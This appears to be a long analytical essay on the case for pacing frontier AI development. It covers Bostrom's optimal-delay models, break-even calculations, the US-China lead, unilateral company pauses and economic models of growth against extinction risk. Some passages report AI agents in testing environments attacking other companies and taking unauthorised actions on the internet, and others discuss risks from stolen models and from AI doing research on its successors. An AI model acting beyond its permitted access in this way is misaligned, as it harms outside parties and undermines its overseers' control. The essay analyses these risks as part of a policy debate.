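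The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount future years at 3% annually, a rate Bostrom uses in his later models, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. Someone who accepts Bostrom's view of whose interests count can therefore reject the assumption of near-immortality, discount the future and still conclude that a considerable risk is worth taking.

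### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of extinction from an immediate launch and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m₀* be the death rate before launch (1/40 a year) and *m₁* the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

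*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

or zero if this is negative. In other words, people should wait as long as another year cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds in ordinary deaths.

A starting risk of 50% makes a useful example. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about that level. The formula then gives:

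| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and when it barely improves, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. For most of the combinations he tries, Bostrom finds that the best delay is under ten years. Several of these delays are still much longer than anything Amodei has proposed, so a person could fully accept the surgery comparison and want a longer delay than he does.

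The formula also overstates the harm of a short wait. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, which is 200 million in a population of 8 billion. The true number is 62 million, because most people are young enough to face little risk for now. Bostrom's simplification matters less over several decades, as today's population ages, but for a delay of a few years it roughly triples the estimated deaths. With the true rate, the 3.9-year wait in the table becomes about five and a half years.

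Bostrom's more detailed models lengthen the best wait in some cases and shorten it in others. Discounting the future at 3% lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, since distant centuries of life count for less. A better quality of life after launch shortens the waits. If life would improve enough, discounting shortens them too, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Risk aversion lengthens the waits. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and Bostrom includes a moderate version of this reluctance, with a value from health economics research.

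A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would make waiting for safer AI much less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. This suggests that both sides could support speeding up medical research while slowing the most dangerous kinds of AI.

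### Fast first, then a short pause

In these models, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic because researchers can't yet study the systems that will matter most. He expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for systems close to superintelligence. Researchers could then examine the real system in confinement and use its abilities in their work. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year, slow over the next several years, and eventually almost stop as only the hardest problems remained.

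Bostrom argues that a month of waiting gains far more safety just after AGI exists than it does now. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years at that point, and in some it is worth speeding up development beforehand. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing raises the expected value in his model, sometimes by making an earlier launch reasonable. This favours the weak version of the case for oversight. He adds that tests are worth much less if the people in charge won't act on the results.

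The weak point of the plan is its assumption that a finished AI system is safe until it is launched. In Bostrom's main models, AI poses no danger while researchers are still studying the finished system, though one variant doubles the ordinary death rate during this pause. But OpenAI's agents attacked other companies from inside a testing environment, and a thief could steal a model that nobody has deployed. If AI systems are by then doing most of the research on their successors, the period just after AGI could be both the most dangerous time and the hardest time to stop.

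Someone would also have to be able to pause. Bostrom most favors a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the lead is a few months at most, and that it is unclear who holds it. He worries that a government moratorium could push AI work into the military, and that a worldwide ban could become permanent.

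### Whose lives count, and who agreed

The paper's sharpest critic is Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences. He finds it strange that a philosopher known for stressing the vast number of people who might live in the future has now left them out. He calls the restriction to a person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because if the conclusions alarm anyone, Bostrom can answer that they are merely what that view implies.

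This is a little unfair, since Bostrom specifies in his subtitle that the paper concerns existing people. But he states some of his conclusions, including the surgery comparison, without repeating that condition, and hurried readers will quote them that way.

Counting future generations makes the best launch date much later. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, points out that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. In one of Binder's examples, AI risk falls by 10% a year and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%. If that 0.1% replaces the individual death rate in Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%, instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching 1% takes roughly 38 years.

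*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that extinction by AI would destroy the long-term future. If AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for eight billion people, but intelligence that began on Earth could still spread through the universe. This argument works only for someone who would value a universe full of such systems about as much as one full of human descendants.

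Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation describes what living people want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects an answer below 1%. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want faster cures for their grandparents. That leaves out the common wish for humanity to have a future.

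Some of Bostrom's evidence suggests that people are more cautious than he assumes in his models. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people still value their lives. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But people so reluctant to trade time for better health seem unlikely to risk all their remaining time on superintelligence.

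Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. But delay would also cause the deaths of people who never agreed to it, and a majority vote would let the healthy decide for the dying. Still, launching superintelligence differs from surgery, because a patient can refuse surgery without stopping the next patient from having it, whereas a failed launch would also kill the people who voted against it.

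Bostrom argues that fairness favours speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch earlier. This assumes these people would receive the new medicine. Bostrom leaves aside the chance that the leading country, or the people who built the system, would take most of the gains. Other critics complain that he omits outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else permanently. This could happen even if the launch succeeded technically.

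Bostrom says that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. In the models, somebody can choose the launch date, but in reality nobody controls it. He has also said that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethical position.

### What newer models would add

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, learned at 20 that she carried a mutation giving her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. She has more reason than most to want faster cancer research, but her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, argues against rushing AI. She expects AI to help biomedical research, but not to cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the dangers of moving so fast. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she thinks progress has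 to wait for clinical trials and is limited by finite biological data and the ethics of experimenting on people. Chess and coding have no such obstacles, so AI's success there is a poor guide to its prospects in medicine.

Andreessen attacked the essay, and someone with his view could reply that delay still matters when trials are slow, because a treatment that starts its trials later also finishes them later. That reply is right if the obstacle is the length of each trial, but not if it is the number of trials the system can run. When hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, a model that suggests further candidates four months sooner only lengthens the queue. Medicine surely has both obstacles, so a delay in AI should mean that some lives are lost, but fewer than the simple multiplication implies.

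Much of the benefit also comes from spreading AI that already exists. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the work of reading the X-rays. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could have been chance, and the trial has not yet shown that fewer women die. Pacing rules would not keep this software out of hospitals, because it does not need a frontier model.

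Businesses are also slow to use the AI they already have. Ravi Kumar argued against a slowdown in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026), published in TIME two weeks after Amodei's first essay. He runs the consulting firm Cognizant, so he sees how companies adopt AI. But Cognizant's *Bridging the AI velocity gap* (2025) describes hardware and models advancing every six to twelve months, while companies take much longer to adopt them and see only modest returns at first. If so, a business that is still learning to use last year's model loses little when next year's arrives four months late.

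This reply has limits, because some of the gains require better AI. Spreading mammography software won't produce a drug that nobody has thought of, and companies may be slow to adopt today's models because those models aren't reliable enough. In The Argument, one contributor defends AI's many small improvements, arguing that the world is good because of lots of small things. Another accepts technological disruption when it raises living standards, but thinks AI threatens jobs and education more than any earlier technology did, even apart from the risk of extinction. A slower pace would give people longer to adapt to those changes, which partly offsets the growth they give up.

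### A break-even calculation

A waiting period of 60 days would delay superintelligence by 126 days, on Gould and Bostock's estimate. About 21.4 million people die in 126 days. If better AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths, the delay costs 2.14 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and

2.14 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.00027

The delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by roughly 0.03 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.97%. This assumes that AI would prevent 10% of all deaths, or 6.2 million a year, which is a large medical benefit, equivalent to curing about three-fifths of fatal cancers.

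The fall in extinction risk needed to break even, in percentage points, changes with the length of the delay and the share of deaths that better AI would prevent:

| Delay | 10% of deaths | 50% of deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 126 days | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 10 years | 0.78 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Counting years of life instead of lives usually lowers these figures, because most people who die this year are old. If better medicine would give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person, the 0.03 drops to about 0.007. Bostrom's near-immortality scenario removes that reduction, since everyone saved would gain centuries, and it also moves the answer towards the last column. Counting future generations lowers every figure in the table, probably by a great deal.

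A 5% chance that the 126-day delay turns into an AI winter, with investment collapsing for ten years, would add about 180 days to the expected delay and more than double the break-even figure, to roughly 0.07 points. wolajacy's worry is therefore serious even if a permanent end is very unlikely, and it is a good reason to prefer rules that let companies keep earning money.

Even the raised figure is small for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. At Irving's 50%, removing 0.03 percentage points means eliminating only about one part in 1,900 of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would need the same delay to remove more than a quarter of it, which is a large reduction for a 126-day delay. At 0.01%, even eliminating the risk would not make up for the deaths. The two sides can therefore agree about every hospital statistic and still reach opposite conclusions. The delay also has to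 lower the risk on balance, and it might not if it gave a less careful developer in China the lead.

Grace thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She adds that a badly designed rule will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers the same small loss. The table supports her on delays of months, if the risk is at least a few per cent and the extra time reduces it noticeably. It supports her less on a ten-year pause, which would have to cut the risk by almost four percentage points if better AI would prevent half of all deaths.

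All these figures also assume that development would otherwise continue uninterrupted. John Thornhill doubts this in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026). He warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and lead governments to overregulate. If so, a modest delay now might prevent a longer one later and get new treatments to patients sooner.

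## Whether rivals would cancel the benefit of slowing down

A slowdown makes people safer only if it delays dangerous AI, and no single company or country can guarantee that. If one slows down and its rivals don't, the capability still arrives, perhaps a few months later, and the developer that reaches it first may be less careful or less answerable to the public than the one that held back. In the argument's notation, *r* then falls to zero or below.

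When Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development in June 2026, it also warned that a one-sided slowdown could backfire, and even reduce safety overall, if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

The objection has little force against the weak version of the claim, because having evaluators in its offices doesn't delay a company or reduce its lead. It does apply to the strong version, which requires delay, because a longer delay gives rivals more time.

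### What Trump and Sacks replied

President Trump answered the September calls mainly by pointing to China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump told journalists in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also dismissed the warnings as "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and said that robots would not take over the world. On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he conceded "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said would not happen.

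Only the remarks about China concern the fourth premise. If the danger is a hoax, slowing down has no benefit for a rival to cancel. The China argument depends on the word "wins", which implies that whoever is ahead at some point will stay ahead or can turn the lead into a permanent advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI grows powerful enough to outweigh these, nobody should assume that Americans would still control it.

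David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave different reasons. He suspected the companies of regulatory capture and told them to slow down on their own if their models frightened them. He also doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down alone, as OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's postponed training run show. But Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and only the government can grant one. Sacks's point about liability also slightly supports his opponents' case. If fear of lawsuits makes a company more careful, its self-interest serves public safety, and it hardly matters whether the motive is altruistic.

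### How far ahead the leaders are

People on both sides of the debate measure the American lead over China in months. In August the AI Futures Project put the lead in raw capability at four to eight months. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead", a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

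The estimates differ partly because Amodei gives an upper limit and the AI Futures Project gives a best guess. Estimates can also differ in what they compare. A comparison of released models leaves out any that American companies have kept internal. When OpenAI shelved a flagship model for failing its safety tests, the gap between released models shrank even though the company's researchers had lost nothing. General benchmark scores also combine many skills, and Chinese developers may be closer on some than on others.

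A lead in months can be measured in two ways. Benchmark comparisons usually measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. For a slowdown, the relevant measure is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. The AI Futures Project, which gives both kinds of figure, thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether, because much of China's progress comes from using American models and methods, and there would be no new ones to use.

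### How much of the lead a slowdown would use

The group doesn't say so, but its two figures imply that an American halt would also slow China, by between one-third and two-thirds as much as it slowed the United States. If China needs 12 months to cover a gap of four to eight months, it must be moving at between one-third and two-thirds of its usual speed.

That makes a rough calculation possible. Let *l* be the lead, *d* the delay that a rule causes and *s* the share of the delay that passes on to the rival. Then

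*remaining lead* = *l* − (1 − *s*) × *d*

The table applies this to three American rules. It assumes a partial slowdown passes on the same share as a complete halt. It uses the modelled delays to superintelligence for the waiting periods, and Larsen and Dean's rough figure of a year for the cap on research computing.

| Rule | Delay | Lead lost if China doesn't slow | If China slows a third as much | If China slows two-thirds as much |
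|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 37 days | 25 days | 12 days |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 126 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 15% cap on research computing | about 365 days | 365 days | 243 days | 122 days |

The 14-day wait would leave the United States ahead even if its lead were only four months (about 122 days). The 60-day wait would use up that lead if China did not slow down, but would leave more than five weeks of it if China slowed a third as much as the United States. A six-month lead would outlast the 60-day wait in either case. The cap would use up an eight-month lead if China slowed a third as much, and would still take four months off it if China slowed two-thirds as much.

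These figures compare the current lead with delays that build up over several generations of models, and the lead could grow or shrink considerably in that time. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but that works only if somebody notices in time. A Chinese laboratory can keep its best model secret just as an American one can, so intelligence agencies would have to detect a lead that the laboratory had good reason to hide.

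Slowing down early also uses up a lead that might be needed more later. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a reason to delay the slowdown until AI is more dangerous and a month of safety research achieves more. It is less sure that the lead would still exist by then, because of theft.

### Copying, theft and chips

A developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. It can also adopt a competitor's published methods or steal its unpublished ones. All three depend on the leader having moved first, so a follower that relies on copying has to slow down when the leader does.

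The risk of theft further weakens the case for racing. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If they race to superhuman AI without fixing this, China could steal it and have it almost as soon as they do. Slowing capability work while hurrying to improve security might therefore give the United States a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives. Anthropic made a small version of this trade when it postponed its next training run, citing the security of its model's weights as one reason.

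The strength of this argument depends on how much Chinese progress is really copied, which nobody outside the Chinese companies knows. The one-year figure is an estimate by people who want a slowdown. Still, slower frontier development would surely slow Chinese companies to some degree, since they can't copy a model that doesn't exist.

A shortage of chips also holds China back. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters much more than a few months' lead in research. More chips let a country run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, and put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. As AI takes over more of the work, computing power translates more directly into speed. On this view, the United States could slow down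 without losing its main advantage.

A cap on research computing is a good test because it limits the use of the advantage Parrack relies on. If China has one unit of computing power and its companies spend 64% of it on research, the share Larsen and Dean assume for a company without restrictions, they use 0.64 units. If the United States has nine units and its companies are held to 15%, they use 1.35, about twice as much. But those 1.35 units belong to several competing companies. Split equally among three, that is 0.45 each, less than China would have if it pooled everything in one project. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

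Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. If they hold, the United States can slow its own research and keep its lead for longer, because its rivals can't buy the chips they would need to catch up.

### Agreement with China

The objection that rivals would race ahead applies when one country slows down alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, makes fun of people who miss this. A supporter keeps proposing that America and China both pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter concedes that a joint pause raises real worries, above all that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat.

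The AI Futures Project expects American rules to gain a year at most, but thinks an international deal could gain years and potentially decades. A deal would also be much harder to police. Both governments would have to accept the same inspectors or find a technical substitute, such as devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic. They would also have to worry about undeclared computing power. And because a deal would leave many chips unused for research, its collapse could set off a very fast race.

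So far the two governments have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Neither government has announced anything that limits how fast anyone develops AI. The incident channel would be useful to governments that later wanted to negotiate a slowdown, though it may offer no more than that.

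China's official response to the pacing proposals was hostile. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Collins (2026) reports in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier: Why experts question the validity of an AI slowdown* that Beijing called this fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

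Guo was objecting to talk of a Chinese threat, and his words don't show what Beijing thinks of the danger from AI itself. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes Xi on that danger in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). In April 2025 Xi urged Communist Party officials to master core technologies such as advanced chips, but he also told them to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". That is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the risk seriously, but not that they would slow down because of it.

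Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also give China reason to see the whole programme as an attempt to keep it behind, which makes a joint slowdown harder to get. Few supporters of pacing discuss this conflict. Lifland would address it by pausing early, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and turning to measures that slow China down only if talks failed.

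### Three promises of deregulation

Until 2026 the companies themselves used China as an argument against restraint, and Abiri collects examples. OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state laws might undermine national security. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. Abiri finds a similar attitude in the Chinese government, which dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

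He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He attributes three promises to this belief.

- **A durable lead.** Abiri answers that AI spreads too fast for a lead to last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up permanent safeguards for a temporary advantage.
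- **Faster innovation.** He answers that well-designed rules often help, because companies hesitate when they can't tell what they will be liable for. He cites environmental law, which in his view did not kill the car industry but gave rise to Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD.
- **Greater national security.** He answers that a country without safeguards becomes less secure. Adversaries soon get better tools for disinformation, small groups later get help with biological weapons, and in the long run countries race to deploy systems that nobody can control.

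Abiri's answer about the lead is his most useful one here, but also the easiest for opponents to turn against him. If American advantages disappear within months anyway, speed gains little, but a country with such a short lead can't slow down for long either. His answer therefore depends on why the gap closes. If followers close it by copying the leader, they will slow down when the leader does. If Chinese companies would have closed it by their own efforts, Abiri's figures support Trump at least as well as they support Abiri.

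The answer about innovation applies to reporting duties, audits and clear liability rules. It does not apply to a cap or a waiting period, because those are meant to slow companies down. Abiri overstates his third answer when he says that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable systems, since that depends on how hard such systems turn out to be to control. But he is right that the sacrifice has to make the country safer on balance, and people who invoke the race seldom try to show that it does.

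### One company pausing alone

Competition among American companies raises the same question on a much shorter timescale. Amodei says the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month when it most needs one.

In the autumn of 2026, this became a public dispute over whether a company that fears its own product should stop. Alexander's post *Against SURA* attacked a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA's adherents think that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their competitors do, that worried employees should resign even from safety jobs, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others race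 on.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause that binds everyone. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that a good outcome may well depend on Plan C, which covers everything else. In one form of Plan C, the more careful companies stay ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their most powerful system only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. This can't happen if the careful companies have already stopped.

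The economist Nicholas Decker agrees. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he argues that safety measures cost money and time, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. (Mechanize, a company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent.)

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, counts Alexander among his heroes but found Plan C alarming. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that in practice it is the same as openly racing to win. In both cases, he says, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can to have room to do good before the bad side arrives. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual pause remains his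 first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies his second.

The plans do differ at the end, when a careful company would stop and use its lead and a company that only wanted to win would not. That difference matters a lot if the lead is a year. If it is less than a month, as CA23 predicts, Buterin is nearly right, because the careful company would race for years to gain a few weeks of caution.

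Irving objects that Alexander chose a weak opponent. Under the plan Irving defends, a company that pauses resumes training if nobody follows. It loses some weeks but not its place in the industry, so Decker's objection mostly no longer applies. Irving adds that a company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and can tighten the definition as others join.

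He also disputes that companies would more readily promise to pause on the condition that others do. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and how they will react, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. This seems true, but it is also a problem for his own plan, because a company that has paused must at some point decide whether its rivals have followed.

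The events of August and September show how hard it can be to tell whether one company's slowdown led a rival to slow down too. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning shortly after OpenAI did. Anthropic may have done so only because AI agents in testing environments had been taking unauthorised action on the internet, though OpenAI could have taken it as a sign that its own pause had worked. A clearer case came on September 12, when Amodei made a commitment on outside evaluators and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. However, evaluators cause almost no delay, so this shows only that a rival will match a commitment that barely slows it down.

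Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that Plan A may fail and that somebody should prepare for that. He doubts that calls to stop do much damage to those preparations, and expects reasonable calls to help with both plans. His view is plausible for one more resignation or public warning, but less so for a complete withdrawal of the careful companies. He concedes that extreme forms could do harm.

### Whom withholding delays

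The same doubt about who is delayed arises when a company keeps a finished model to itself. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies the choice between restricting a model and releasing its weights for anyone to download. Withholding delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A foreign government or a rich criminal group can steal the model, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a competitor's version, but the volunteers who maintain free software usually can't.

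In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which is also how much immediate release would raise its chance of having the capability by then. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates give the following results after one year.

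| Group | Has a substitute although the model was withheld | Added by releasing it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | close to 100 points |

With these rates, withholding the model hinders defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is aimed at, as happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. But release helps opportunistic attackers most, since they have few alternatives, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is generally better. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the range of values he allows.

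The rates are assumptions, and given the size of the American lead, they may be too low for some purposes. If Chinese developers match the leading American developers after four to eight months and let anyone download the result, withholding an American model keeps that level of ability from opportunists and everyone else only for those months. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, which is the reason for giving selected defenders a model before everyone else.

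Commey's condition for such a head start is that the defenders finish putting protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose they need three months on average, a rate of 4 a year, and the public release follows after six months. With his rate for attackers, the chance of success is

4 / (4 + 0.95) × (1 − e^(−4.95 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.74

If the public release comes after three months instead, the chance falls to about 0.57.

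## Economic models that weigh delay against risk

Commey's rates are assumptions, and so are most of the numbers in economists' models of AI risk. The models are still useful because their builders have to state how dangerous AI is, what people lose by waiting for it, and how much safer the extra time makes people. The third premise, that delay does more good than harm, depends on those quantities. The earlier break-even calculation counted lives but left out money, which economists consider first.

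### Growth against the risk of extinction

Suppose an AI makes everyone richer for as long as it runs, but might kill everyone in any given year. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run it. In his model, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year carries a chance δ of extinction. After *n* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gn*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δ*n*). Society chooses *n* to make

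e^(−δ*n*) × *u*(*c*)

as large as possible. Here *u*(*c*) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from consuming *c* a year, and death counts as zero. Another year is worth the danger as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and brings 10%. Society should continue. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

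How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe it with a number, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year at γ = 2 is

*v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1

which is 6 today and reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. Growth of 10% a year gets there in about 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.045), or 4%. Jones's results for three values of γ differ enormously:

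| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones admits that he made up the 1% risk. If the risk were 2% a year, even the first year would bring a 12% loss for a 10% gain, so society should not run the AI at all, whichever row of the table is right.

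He also considers a version in which society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. With γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence fairly soon also relied on longer lives. Medical progress is therefore a stronger argument than growth for an opponent of delay who wants to justify a large risk.

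For a short delay, lost growth can matter more than lost lives. In the earlier example, where AI raises growth from 5% to 10% a year, a 126-day delay left the economy about 1.6% smaller. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, losing 1.6% of consumption is as bad as losing

0.016 / 6 ≈ 0.27%

of every future year. The delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.27 percentage points to make up for that. This is ten times the 0.03 points that would make up for the deaths, if better AI would prevent one death in ten. Curvature matters here too. At γ = 2, *v* is 13 once consumption has doubled, and the figure drops to 0.12 points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will find either number small. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the delay, since even eliminating the whole risk would not pay for the lost growth.

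These are American values. Jones points out that poorer people, for whom extra consumption is worth more, would be readier to gamble.

In Jones's model, society can run the AI or stop it, but waiting never makes it safer. This is a large gap when weighing delay against risk. Jones acknowledges it, and says it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. Results from such models can also be fragile. The post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends his model to pauses. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

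### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much society should pay to make AI less dangerous, assuming that somebody will build it anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

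His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations.

Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges. The average best spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and zero in a third of them. Zero is right when

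*effectiveness* × *years* × *willingness to pay* < 1

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and willingness to pay is what people would give to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and the best policy would change from one of the largest public programmes in history to nothing.

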